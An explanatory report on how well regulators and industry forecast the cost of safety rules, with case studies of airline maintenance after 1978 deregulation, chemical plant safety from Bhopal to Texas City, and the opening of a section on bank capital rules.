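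In the CFC case, manufacturers spent the two years before the rule looking for substitutes. Harrington and colleagues argue that an immediate rule would probably have cost nearly as much as forecasters first estimated. A company that protests a rule, wins a delay and then complies cheaply has therefore not necessarily exaggerated the cost, because the delay may have lowered it. The delay also leaves people unprotected in the meantime.

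Other errors come from how agencies work. Some overestimated the number of workers or the amount of pollution that needed attention. Agencies that must defend a rule in court have reason to base their forecasts on existing technology and to estimate the highest likely cost. Agencies often soften a rule between proposing it and making it final, sometimes days before publication and without updating the forecast. Forecasts that are too low are more likely to be corrected, because companies complain loudly about them and have no reason to complain about forecasts that are too high.

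Industry forecasts are less reliable. In 12 cases that Hart Hodges examined in 1997, the forecast exceeded the later figure every time and was more than double it in 11. Harrington and colleagues object that some of his comparisons set one forecast against a later forecast. Still, it is not surprising that industry forecasts run high, because companies benefit from making a proposed rule look expensive. They also have little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way of meeting a rule that may never take effect, so even an honest company may quote the price of equipment already on sale. Either reason could explain the $500 forecast for air bags.

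### Simpson's objection

Simpson (2011) shows in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, an EPA working paper, that regulators don't necessarily overestimate costs when the ratio of forecast to actual cost averages more than 1. Many reviews conclude from such an average that they do.

Averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost can make forecasts look too high when they were too low in total. For example, if a regulator forecasts that two rules will cost $100 million each, and they cost $50 million and $200 million, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, which suggests the forecasts were 25% too high, although firms paid $250 million against a total forecast of $200 million. This happens because an overestimate can produce a ratio of 5 or 10, while an underestimate can only produce one between 0 and 1. In Simpson's example, the forecast is 100 and the cost is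 equally likely to be 50 or 150. That forecast is right on average, yet the average ratio is 1⅓.

Counting how many forecasts were too high has a similar weakness. If nine rules cost $90 million each and a tenth costs $190 million, the average is $100 million. A regulator who forecasts $100 million for each rule gets the total right but is too high on nine of the ten. Simpson expects costs to be lopsided in this way because total cost is a unit cost multiplied by a number of units, and occasionally both are large. It may also be that companies usually find a cheap way to comply but occasionally find none.

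He then tested whether forecasts tended to match outcomes across 18 rules for which he could find both, and could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. This is weak evidence that they were unbiased, as he acknowledges. Only one of the 18 was an EPA rule, and eight came from the Netherlands, where forecasts were unusually good. His criticism of the averages is much stronger than his own result. That criticism leaves Harrington and colleagues' main finding about unit costs mostly intact, since they did not average ratios. Forecasts were also too high for seven of the eight rules based on permits or charges, so regulators probably do have a real problem forecasting that kind of rule.

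In Simpson's sample, the ratio of forecast to actual cost for individual rules ran from about 0.2 to 11. A 2005 review by the White House budget office, which he summarises, covered more rules, including some of NHTSA's. Of the 40 rules with comparable figures, 16 had forecasts that were too high, 12 too low and 12 about right. So a firm that expects a new rule to cost less than the government forecasts will often be wrong.

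### Which costs fall when everybody has to pay

A mandate can lower the cost it imposes, partly because of the learning curve. Suppose a carmaker could fit a feature for $400 while it is on only 1% of new cars. If every new car has it, manufacturers build 100 times as many over the same period, or 6.6 doublings. At 7% per doubling, the cost falls by 38%, to about $247. Buyers who valued the feature at $250 would then be willing to cover its cost, so the mandate could remove the shortfall in what buyers would pay that made it necessary.

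Costs fall as manufacturers gain experience, so a firm that adopts a safety feature early pays more than its rivals do later, and those rivals get much of the benefit of its experience for free. Simons counts the output of all manufacturers together, which fits an industry that buys from shared suppliers. The first American carmakers to adopt air bags after 1984 paid well over twice what every carmaker paid in 2007.

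This applies to hardware that factories can mass-produce, but much less to work that engineers must repeat for every model, as with roof strength. Some costs are hardly recorded. Simons deliberately leaves out redesign work that adds no permanent equipment, such as moving a car's controls to meet a standard. According to Harrington and colleagues, agencies do not count the costs of managers' attention, disrupted production and innovations that firms did not get to. GAO found that agencies also did not add up the total yearly cost of their rules to the industry.

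Estimates of such hidden costs vary widely. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of 11 industries in which each extra dollar of reported spending on pollution control was associated with only about 80 cents of extra total cost, presumably because firms saved money elsewhere. In a study of steelmaking, the figure was as high as $12.

Cars provide a partial record of lost performance, because the weight of safety equipment uses extra fuel on every trip. The driver's air bag went from 26 pounds to 4, though the missing knee bar may account for part of that drop. Simons applies no learning curve to weight and holds it constant unless studies from different years show a change. He estimates the weight of the stronger roofs that NHTSA later required at about 35 pounds in a 2019 car. The alignment tax consists mostly of skilled labour, delay and lost performance, so the falling price of air bags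 is a poor guide to how it will change.

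## Airline maintenance after fares were freed in 1978

Maintaining an airliner takes skilled labour and time on the ground, when the plane earns nothing. Mass production made air bags cheap, but it does not do the same for maintenance, which airlines must pay for every year. Passengers cannot see whether the work has been done well. Maintenance is therefore an obvious place to save money when fare competition increases, as it did in the United States after 1978. Congress freed fares that year but kept the safety rules, so the case shows how firms treat safety when competition grows and the legal minimum stays in place.

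### What the 1978 Act changed

The federal government had controlled airlines' prices, routes and safety standards since 1938, according to *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector and the 1978 Airline Deregulation* (Navasarkian, 2022). The airlines had lobbied for regulation after a run of accidents in the mid-1930s, claiming that unfair competition endangered the public. By the 1970s the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set rules for pilot training, maintenance and flight operations, and sent inspectors to check that airlines followed them.

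The *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* directed the Civil Aeronautics Board to rely as much as possible on competition. A new airline still had to show that it was fit, willing and able to fly, but it no longer had to show that the public needed its service (Kansas State University, *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*). An existing airline could add one route a year without review. The Board gradually lost its powers and closed, while the FAA kept its authority over safety.

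The Act also says that Congress intended no reduction in safety. It required the Secretary of Transportation to report every January on how deregulation was affecting safety and how many inspectors the FAA needed. The first report was due in January 1980, and *The Effect of the Airline Deregulation Act on the Level of Air Safety* (Department of Transportation, 1980) went to Congress that May.

### Why people expected airlines to cut maintenance

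While the Board controlled fares, airlines competed on service and may have kept their planes safer than the FAA required. If so, competition on fares could have forced them to give up some of that margin. McKenzie (1991) defends deregulation in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* but accepts that there were solid grounds to fear this.

In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, Moses and Savage (1990) explain why the market might not stop airlines from cutting maintenance. Crashes are too rare for passengers to learn from them which airlines are careful, and insurers usually base premiums on the record of the whole industry. An airline close to bankruptcy has another reason to take risks, because its shareholders have little left to lose in a crash. But it may hope that a rival will buy it, and a crash would lower the price. Moses and Savage therefore think only data can settle the question.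 They add that some cuts could benefit passengers, if regulation had led to more maintenance than passengers would have chosen to pay for.

Pilots thought the cuts were real. In a 1986 survey by their union, 10% said their airline frequently pressured them to fly with more equipment out of order than the rules allowed, and another 40% said this happened sometimes. About half thought their planes had too many postponed repairs. The union was not neutral. Pilots at loss-making airlines were more likely to say that deregulation had harmed safety, but they may also have been angry about their pay or worried about their jobs. Still, pilots know more about a plane's condition than anyone except its mechanics.

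### The accident trend

Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, fitted a trend to the accident rate of large US airlines from 1955 to 1977 and extended it to later years. Rates after 1978 stayed close to the trend, with no statistically significant break. Rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above it, which she thought was worth watching but could have been chance.

Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, got the same result when he repeated the test with data up to 1996. But when he projected the 1960–1978 trend forward instead, the accident rate after 1980 was well above that trend. Accidents per flight had fallen by 5.6% a year in the 1960s and 8.2% a year in the 1970s, but they fell by only 2.1% a year in the 1980s and then stopped falling. The starting year probably explains part of the disagreement. Rose's trend includes the late 1950s, when accident rates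 hardly improved, so it predicts slower progress than Savage's.

Savage doubts that deregulation caused the slowdown in safety gains. The large gains of the 1960s and 1970s came from jets and better air traffic control, and nothing comparable arrived in the 1980s. Airlines kept flying the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s, and he thinks they would have done so even if fares had stayed regulated.

If airlines had cut maintenance dangerously, more accidents should have started with equipment failure. Rose reports a study by Oster and Zorn in which the rate of such accidents among established airlines was 71% lower in 1979 to 1985 than in 1970 to 1978. The same group's total accident rate fell by 54%.

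### Longer intervals between engine overhauls

Kennet (1993), in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, examined engine histories from the manufacturer Pratt & Whitney. He found that engines ran significantly longer between major overhauls after deregulation, even allowing for other influences, but did not shut down in flight more often. He concluded that airlines had responded to competition by timing overhauls better.

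Kennet's later paper, *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance* (1994), supports this reading. It used the histories of 42 engines to test a model in which an airline weighs the cost of an overhaul against the expected cost of running the engine longer and risking a failure. The model fitted the airlines' behaviour after deregulation but not before. Apparently airlines with protected fares had overhauled engines on some other basis, and price competition made them weigh these costs.

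With only 42 engines, a small rise in failures would be hard to detect. Engines are also a favourable case, because an airline pays for the diverted flights and repairs after every shutdown, and quickly learns if it has stretched a maintenance interval too far. Other parts can wear for years without the crew noticing.

### Profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether less profitable airlines had more accidents. She followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) the year before, because a crash reduces profits. She also allowed for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan operations, and changes that affected all airlines in a given year.

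Her model treats the number of accidents as random around an expected value:

expected accidents = number of flights × e^(b × margin + other factors).

She estimated b, the coefficient on margin, at −0.97. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, therefore had about 7% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42. The effect on fatal accidents was larger but less certain, with a margin 5 points higher associated with a reduction of more than 15%.

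Good managers might simply be good at both profits and safety. To check this, Rose also compared each airline with its own average over the years, and the effect became stronger. It varied with the size of the airline. The table applies her estimates from these comparisons to a margin 5 points higher:

| Airline's average flights a year | Accidents, 1957 to 1986 | Reported incidents, 1981 to 1986 |
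|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 13% fewer | 19% fewer |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 9% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Over 225,000 | 3% fewer (could be chance) | 4% more |

An incident is a hazardous event that does not cause serious injury or substantial damage. Incidents are much more common than accidents, which makes the estimates more precise, but airlines report many of them themselves. If struggling airlines reported a smaller share of their incidents, the true effect at small and medium-sized airlines would be larger than the table shows. Underreporting in bad years could also explain why large airlines seemed to have more incidents in good years.

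Savage points out that three-quarters of Rose's data predate deregulation, so her result may partly reflect richer airlines buying safer jets sooner in the 1960s and 1970s. This is a reasonable objection to her accident figures but not her incident figures, which all come from the 1980s. Evans, using about 100 airlines, found nearly the same effect as Rose, but GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1988) counted equal numbers of studies that found no link between finances and safety and studies that found at least a weak one. Rose thought the earlier studies had missed the link because they covered few years and mostly the largest airlines.

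Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, later found that accidents and incidents were more common at airlines whose profits were close to their targets than at airlines far above or below them. This makes sense because a manager who is slightly short of a target has the most to gain from postponing a repair. It also suggests that testing only whether safety rises or falls steadily with profit can miss part of the problem.

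### How little passengers punish a crash

An airline's insurance covers most of the direct cost of a crash but not the loss of customers. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) measured that loss in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*. They found that crashes had little or no effect on traffic before deregulation. After 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, airlines lost an average of 10 to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, but this result was barely statistically significant. Tylenol lost far more of its customers after the 1982 poisonings.

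An airline's share price fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day after a crash with passengers aboard, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Borenstein and Zimmerman call this small compared with the total cost of an accident to society. Rose cites Mitchell and Maloney's finding that when a pilot was at fault, higher insurance premiums accounted for a third to a half of the lost value. So insurers do charge individual airlines more for bad records to some extent, contrary to the general rule that Moses and Savage describe.

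Rose warns against concluding that reputation doesn't matter. Passengers may stay with an airline after a crash because one crash tells them little about it, and they might leave quickly if they learned that it had cut corners. Crash data cannot show whether this is true or whether passengers pay no attention. But passengers had few ways to learn that an airline had cut corners. GAO found no measure that could objectively compare the safety of individual airlines, because accidents were too rare and FAA inspectors did not use standard procedures.

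### Evidence of harm

The strongest evidence of harm concerns new airlines. Barnett and Higgins, whose work Rose reviews, found that between 1979 and 1986 a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones. However, the passenger deaths on new airlines came from only three crashes, each on a different airline. Evans found that new airlines had fewer than half as many accidents of all kinds as established ones, other things being equal. McKenzie objects that Barnett and Higgins assume deregulation did nothing to make established airlines safer.

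Savage found that new airlines had about 50% more accidents and incidents per flight than established airlines between 1991 and 1995. He then made what he calls crude estimates of the extra deaths per year due to deregulation:

| Source of extra risk | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|
| New airlines | 1.3 |
| Airlines recently in bankruptcy | 2.5 |
| Small commuter planes replacing jets | 5.2 to 8 |

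The total is 9 to 12 deaths. The estimate for bankrupt airlines depends on Rose's average effect, which she did not find at large airlines. The largest part of the total has little to do with maintenance, since commuter planes were riskier than jets anyway. Savage compares these deaths with the 200 to 300 road deaths a year that he estimates deregulation prevented by getting people to fly instead of drive. McKenzie's estimates of the same benefit range from 27 to almost 1,700 a year, so its size is very uncertain.

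*The Impact of Deregulation on the Employment and Wages of Airline Mechanics* estimates that 5,000 to 7,000 maintenance jobs shifted from the big established airlines to smaller ones. Rose found that safety depended most on profits among the smaller airlines.

### Eastern, ValuJet and Alaska Airlines

Eastern Air Lines was one of the six large airlines for which Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents. It lost money for much of the 1980s and entered bankruptcy in 1989. In 1990 federal prosecutors charged the company and several of its managers with falsifying maintenance records to keep planes flying, by signing for work that mechanics had not done. No known fatal crash resulted, so the accident figures would not have shown the problem. Savage thought that something was wrong at financially stressed airlines in the early 1980s, including well-known ones, and that the country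 had been lucky.

ValuJet, a low-fare airline founded after deregulation, hired outside companies to do its heavy maintenance. In 1996 mechanics at one of them, SabreTech, removed old oxygen generators from ValuJet planes and packed them without the safety caps that stop them from firing. The boxes went into the hold of flight 592, where the generators started or fed a fire, and all 110 people aboard died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, blamed SabreTech for the packing, ValuJet for not supervising its contractor, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in that kind of hold. The FAA had earlier rejected such a requirement because of its cost, but adopted one in 1998.

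Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed in January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard, after the threads wore away in the nut of a large screw that moved the horizontal tail. Investigators found that the airline had not lubricated the part enough. Alaska had lengthened the interval between lubrications in several steps, which the FAA had accepted, and this made it more likely that one missed or careless lubrication would be fatal. Kennet had found the same kind of saving harmless in engines, but a worn nut cost the airline nothing until it failed. The design also had no backup to hold the tail if the threads gave way, which was the responsibility of the manufacturer and of the FAA, which certified the aircraft.

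These crashes show that an airline could follow an approved schedule and still be unsafe, and that hiring a contractor could leave nobody clearly in charge of the work. They do not prove that price competition was to blame, since an established airline can neglect lubrication under any system of fares.

Airlines have contracted out much more of their heavy maintenance since then, some of it to workshops abroad. Foreign workshops have not always faced the same rules as American ones. The FAA did not issue a rule extending drug and alcohol testing to their mechanics until December 2024, twelve years after Congress asked for it. Yet from early 2009 until an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, no accident to a US airline's passenger jet killed more than one person. Outsourcing has therefore not caused a visible rise in deaths, but neither did Eastern's falsified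 maintenance records, so deaths may not reveal poor maintenance.

### How much the legal minimum explains

The best evidence that the rules mattered comes from commuter airlines. In 1978 the FAA tightened their requirements for pilots, training, maintenance and equipment, just as fare competition was increasing. Their passenger death rate in 1979–1985 was less than half the rate in 1970–1978, mostly because there were fewer accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather. Savage attributes most of the improvement to larger turboprop planes, which went from 23% of the commuter fleet in 1978 to 72% in 1994. But much of that change came after 1985, and new planes do not improve pilot training, so the rules probably account for a substantial share of the improvement.

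Enforcement was much weaker than the rules. The number of large airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the FAA kept cutting staff until 1984. Inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5, and an FAA official admitted that routine inspections were "mostly left undone". When the agency audited the industry in 1984, it found enough violations to impose large fines on well-known airlines. Accidents did not rise in those years. Savage suggests that airlines may still have been benefiting from earlier spending on training, aircraft and parts, in which case the harm from cutting back would have appeared only later.

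Passengers' reactions were too weak to explain why airlines stayed safe. The rules explain more, especially at commuter airlines. They may also explain more at the largest airlines, where Rose suggests that closer FAA scrutiny may be one reason safety did not vary with profits. But the long fall in accidents began well before 1978 and was due mostly to better aircraft and air traffic control, which remained despite fare competition and thin inspection.

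## Chemical plants, from Bhopal in 1984 to Texas City and after

Airline passengers at least choose who flies them, while most people who live beside a chemical plant buy nothing from it.

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a pesticide ingredient, at a plant in Bhopal, India. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The water set off a reaction that heated the tank, and the vapour drifted over the crowded neighbourhoods nearby and killed thousands of people. Several safeguards should have prevented or limited the leak:

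| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the liquid cold, so that any reaction would be slow | Managers had shut it off about six months earlier |
| Scrubber | Neutralize escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby, and too small for a leak of this size |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Out of service until workers replaced a corroded pipe |
| Water sprays | Knock gas out of the air | Could not reach the height at which the gas escaped |

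Cost-cutting explains part of this. Indian farmers had bought less pesticide than Union Carbide expected, the plant was losing money, and its managers had cut crews and training. Shutting off the refrigeration saved a small amount on electricity and coolant. But the scrubber and the flare probably could not have handled so large a leak even in working order, which was a design fault. Union Carbide has always said that a worker let the water in deliberately. Even if that is true, it does not explain why the safeguards were idle.

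### The industry's own code

Bhopal also hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. A company that spent more on safety therefore gained little reputation from it, and could lose the reputation it had because of a rival's accident. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one firm's accident did more harm to other chemical firms after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up a self-regulatory body.

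The industry responded with Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted in October 1989. All of the association's members, about 180 companies that produced most of the industry's output, had to take part. The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices, covering matters such as pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbours. The codes prescribed activities and left the results to each company. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but chose by how much, and King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could have counted.

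Each company graded itself once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had held back partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other.

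### Why such a code can attract the worst performers

Suppose membership dues are $1 million a year. Following the code costs a careful company another $1 million and a careless one another $10 million, because the careful company already does most of what the code requires. Membership also reassures regulators and neighbours, which is worth $3 million to the careful company and $6 million to the careless one, which has more to fear from their attention.

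If somebody checks that members do the work, the careful company gains $1 million by joining, and the careless company stays out because joining would lose it $5 million. If nobody checks, the careless company can pay its dues, skip the work and gain $5 million. The careful company also does better by skipping any of the work it was not already doing. Once outsiders notice that members are no safer than other companies, membership no longer reassures them, and the careful company has no reason to pay its dues.

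Some scholars thought a code could work without penalties, because chief executives might feel ashamed in front of their peers, companies might come to share new values, and members could teach each other cheaper ways to cut pollution. King and Lenox tested whether these scholars were right.

### What King and Lenox found

They used the toxic emissions that US plants had to report to EPA from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, and 130 of those firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals for which the law required companies to report smaller spills, so a pound of a chemical with a one-pound reporting threshold counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then scored each plant by comparing its emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its branch of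 the industry, and averaged the scores for each firm.

Members were larger and better known than other firms, polluted more for their size and line of business, and improved more slowly. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and improvement sped up after 1990, but members improved no faster than before the programme began. Lenox, who then taught at Duke, told its student newspaper that public pressure and more efficient production explained most of the industry's progress (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)).

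King and Lenox were more cautious about members' slower improvement. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not speed up its members' progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants up to 2001 with a different method and also found that members did not reduce pollution more than similar non-members.

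King and Lenox found stronger evidence that members skipped the work when nobody checked than that the code attracted poor performers. The association dated back to 1872, and existing members had to adopt Responsible Care to stay, so most of the 130 firms had presumably joined for other reasons. King and Lenox also found little sign that dirty firms rushed to join after the code was introduced or that clean ones left.

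Self-regulation may still have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and concluded that taking part in the programme made members safer. To separate the programme's effect from the kind of firm that joins it, they used pressure from pollution regulators, which pushes firms to join but, they argued, has no direct effect on accidents. This is debatable, because a firm under pressure over pollution may also replace old equipment, which could itself prevent accidents. The result is plausible, though, because a company that has an explosion loses its own plant and workers, while its emissions mostly harm other people. Companies therefore had reason to follow advice on preventing explosions even if nobody enforced it.

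The association later replaced the codes with a formal management system and from 2005 required outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents. Because serious accidents are rare, they could have missed a modest effect.

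King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's programme, which one scholar credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry had few firms, little price competition and a strong regulator. Its association twice gave the regulator its own findings on a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

### The rules of 1992 and 1996

In 1989, the same month that the chemical industry adopted its code, an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Texas killed 23 workers. The next year Congress told two agencies to write rules against chemical accidents. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992. It is a management-system standard and applies to plants holding more than set amounts of dangerous chemicals. Its main requirements work as follows:

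- In a hazard analysis, engineers and operators go through a process piece by piece and ask what would happen if, say, a valve stuck or a tank overfilled. The company must resolve what they find and repeat the exercise every five years.
- Under change control, the company must work out in writing how a change to equipment or procedures affects safety, and train the operators, before making the change.
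- Mechanical integrity means inspecting and testing vessels, pipes, relief valves and alarms on a schedule, and correcting faults.
- At least every three years, the company must audit its own compliance.

EPA's 1996 risk management rule protects people outside the plant. Its strictest tier copies OSHA's requirements, including hazard analyses, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026). Each plant must file a plan that describes what its worst release could do to its surroundings. The plans were public at first, but in 1999 Congress restricted access to the parts about the effects of a release.

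The cost of such rules is hard to predict because a plant may be able to resolve the same finding with either a new written procedure or new equipment costing millions. The companies that owned the Texas City refinery faced this choice for over a decade.

### The explosion at Texas City

The Texas City refinery, the third largest in the United States, belonged to Amoco until BP merged with Amoco in 1999. This account follows *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

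On 23 March 2005 operators were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without draining any, contrary to the written procedure. The tower's level gauge could measure only the bottom nine feet. By about 1 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room display showed less than eight. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Managers had known before the start-up that the gauge was faulty. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row and were probably exhausted.

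The liquid spilled into a pipe that ran from the top of the tower down to its relief valves, 148 feet below. The liquid's weight tripled the pressure at the valves, which opened for six minutes and sent the liquid to a drum with a 113-foot stack open to the air. The drum overflowed, and liquid shot out of the stack, fell to the ground and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in or near office trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. It injured 180 others and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion.

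### The flare nobody paid for

A flare system has a vessel that catches liquid and a burner that burns off the remaining gas. The Board concluded that one would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe (Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). The refinery's owners had several opportunities to install one:

| Year | Proposal or project | Cost | Outcome |
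|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Eliminate open stacks at Amoco's refineries | | Amoco set aside no money because it did not expect regulators to require the change |
| 1993 | New sewers and flares for every unit | $400 million | Amoco rejected it as too expensive |
| 1997 | Replace this unit's worn drum and stack | | Amoco installed similar equipment, contrary to its own safety standard |
| 2002 | Make a nearby unit's new flare line large enough for this unit too | $150,000 for the larger pipe | BP chose the smaller pipe |
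| 2002–03 | Remove or control streams going to the stacks | Rose from $6 million to $89 million | BP did only what an EPA limit on benzene waste required |

None of these figures is the price of a flare for this unit. The $150,000 covers only the extra width of the shared pipe, not the work of connecting the unit to it. The $400 million also paid for new sewers across the refinery. But even the $89 million project would have paid for itself if it had cut the chance of a $1.5 billion accident by six percentage points. The stack had already released flammable material in eight serious incidents, which neither Amoco nor BP investigated.

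So this feature would probably have saved more in accident costs than it cost, but the refinery still went without it. One reason is that the managers who would have paid for it were unlikely to benefit. Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion reported that managers found it easier to put off spending on equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch".

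The law also gave them little reason to act. In 1992 OSHA cited the refinery over relief valves on another unit that did not discharge to a safe place, and suggested a flare. Amoco replied that its design followed the petroleum industry's guideline. OSHA withdrew the citation in 1994 and never came back to check. The 1992 standard requires relief systems to follow generally accepted engineering practice, but the industry's guideline did not cover overfilled towers or explain that flares were safer than open stacks. A rule based on industry practice can bring a careless company up to its rivals' level, but it will not push the whole industry beyond that level.

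### Budget cuts and good injury rates

Amoco and BP cut the Texas City refinery's capital spending by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and its maintenance spending by 41% during the 1990s. After the two companies merged, BP's chief executive asked for a further 25% cut in running costs. The head of one BP refinery considered this unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City came close to the target, and its stated strategy was to cut costs faster than other refiners. Its training staff fell from 28 to eight.

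Competition also affected the refinery through comparisons with similar refineries. BP found that Texas City spent more on maintenance than they did, so in 2004 the managers adopted a goal of closing the 25% gap. But the money was going largely on breakdowns, since the refinery ranked 79th of 82 in the country for the share of time its equipment was fit to run, and the comparison made the cost of past neglect look like waste. The refinery earned over $1 billion in 2004, more than any other in BP, yet that autumn BP's refining executives asked it to cut spending by another 25% in 2005.

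BP executives believed the Texas City refinery was getting safer, because fewer workers were getting hurt. In July 2004 its managers reported their best injury rate ever. But leaks and spills from its equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Injury rates mostly reflect frequent accidents, such as falls, while explosions come from corroded pipes, faulty gauges and skipped inspections, and may not happen for years. BP's refining safety chief later said executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved.

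Bonuses made this worse. In 2002 the refinery completed 95% of its process safety tasks on time. In 2003 BP dropped that measure from the bonus formula, and by 2004 the figure had fallen to 79%. Staff routinely ticked off safety requirements that they had not met.

BP commissioned an independent panel led by James Baker, a former Secretary of State, after the Chemical Safety Board urged it to. In January 2007 the panel reported significant process safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries and found that BP had relied too much on injury rates to measure process safety.

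OSHA had inspected Texas City several times before 2005, mostly after deaths, but few of its inspectors had the training to examine a refinery's processes. It had also concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates, so it was poorly placed to notice a dangerous plant whose injury rate was low. After the explosion OSHA found 301 egregious, willful violations and fined BP $21 million, its largest fine until then but only about 1.4% of the losses. BP promised to remove the open stacks that handled flammable material at all five refineries, and there were 17.

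### Whether accidents fell

EPA counted 147 accidents serious enough for plants to report under its rule in 2014 and 81 in 2023, a fall of 45%, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026). This is the best trend available, but it is weak evidence about the original rules because it starts 22 years after OSHA's standard. The counts also don't account for the number of plants in each year or the severity of the accidents. Still, the fall is probably too large to be chance, and it came almost entirely under the 1996 rule, since EPA had repealed most of its 2017 additions before companies had to comply with them.

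The record of individual companies is less encouraging. AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health specialists, reports that by 2025 the Board had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from Texas City. Yet in 2022 two workers died in a release and fire at a refinery in Toledo, Ohio, that BP ran with a partner. The Board referred to Texas City in its report on that accident.

### The rules and the Board in late 2026

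EPA has changed or proposed to change its rule four times in ten years. The version it issued in March 2024 requires refineries and chemical plants to study safer technologies, and requires some of them to adopt at least one practicable measure. It also requires outside audits after certain accidents. Companies have until May 2027 to meet most of these requirements, according to Mondaq.

In February 2026 EPA proposed to drop most of the 2024 requirements. Only new processes would need the study of safer technologies, and outside audits would disappear or apply only to plants with two reportable accidents in five years (National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026)). EPA says the changes would remove duplication with OSHA's standard, and cites the fall in accidents as evidence that the older requirements were enough. It planned to finish in late 2026 but had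 apparently issued no final rule by early December. A company that prepares early for the 2024 requirements risks paying for measures its rivals may never have to take, as carmakers did when the government kept postponing its air bag rule.

The Chemical Safety Board has called the proposal "a significant step backwards", according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). The Board can't issue rules or fines. It has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million a year. For the second year in a row, the White House has asked Congress to give it no funding, arguing that it duplicates EPA's work.

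On 26 May 2026 a tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The next week a House committee was due to consider cutting the Chemical Safety Board's budget to about $8.2 million (Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*). It approved $14 million instead, though the full House and the Senate still had to agree (KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026)).

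The Board was still working in November, when it renewed a warning about equipment that lets operators shut off a leak from a safe distance. It has linked the lack of this equipment to three disasters in 2019. Its recommendations to EPA and OSHA on the subject had been open for more than two years, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026).

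## Bank rules that let banks measure their own risk, from 1996

The 1992 rules let American chemical companies choose how to manage their hazards. Bank regulators have gone further since 1996 by letting large banks calculate how much protection they need.

Capital protects a bank's depositors and other lenders from losses. It is the part of the bank's funding that belongs to its owners. A bank with €100 million of loans and €8 million of capital can lose €8 million before its depositors or other lenders lose anything. The bank lends out its capital like the rest of its funding, rather than keeping it as cash in a vault.

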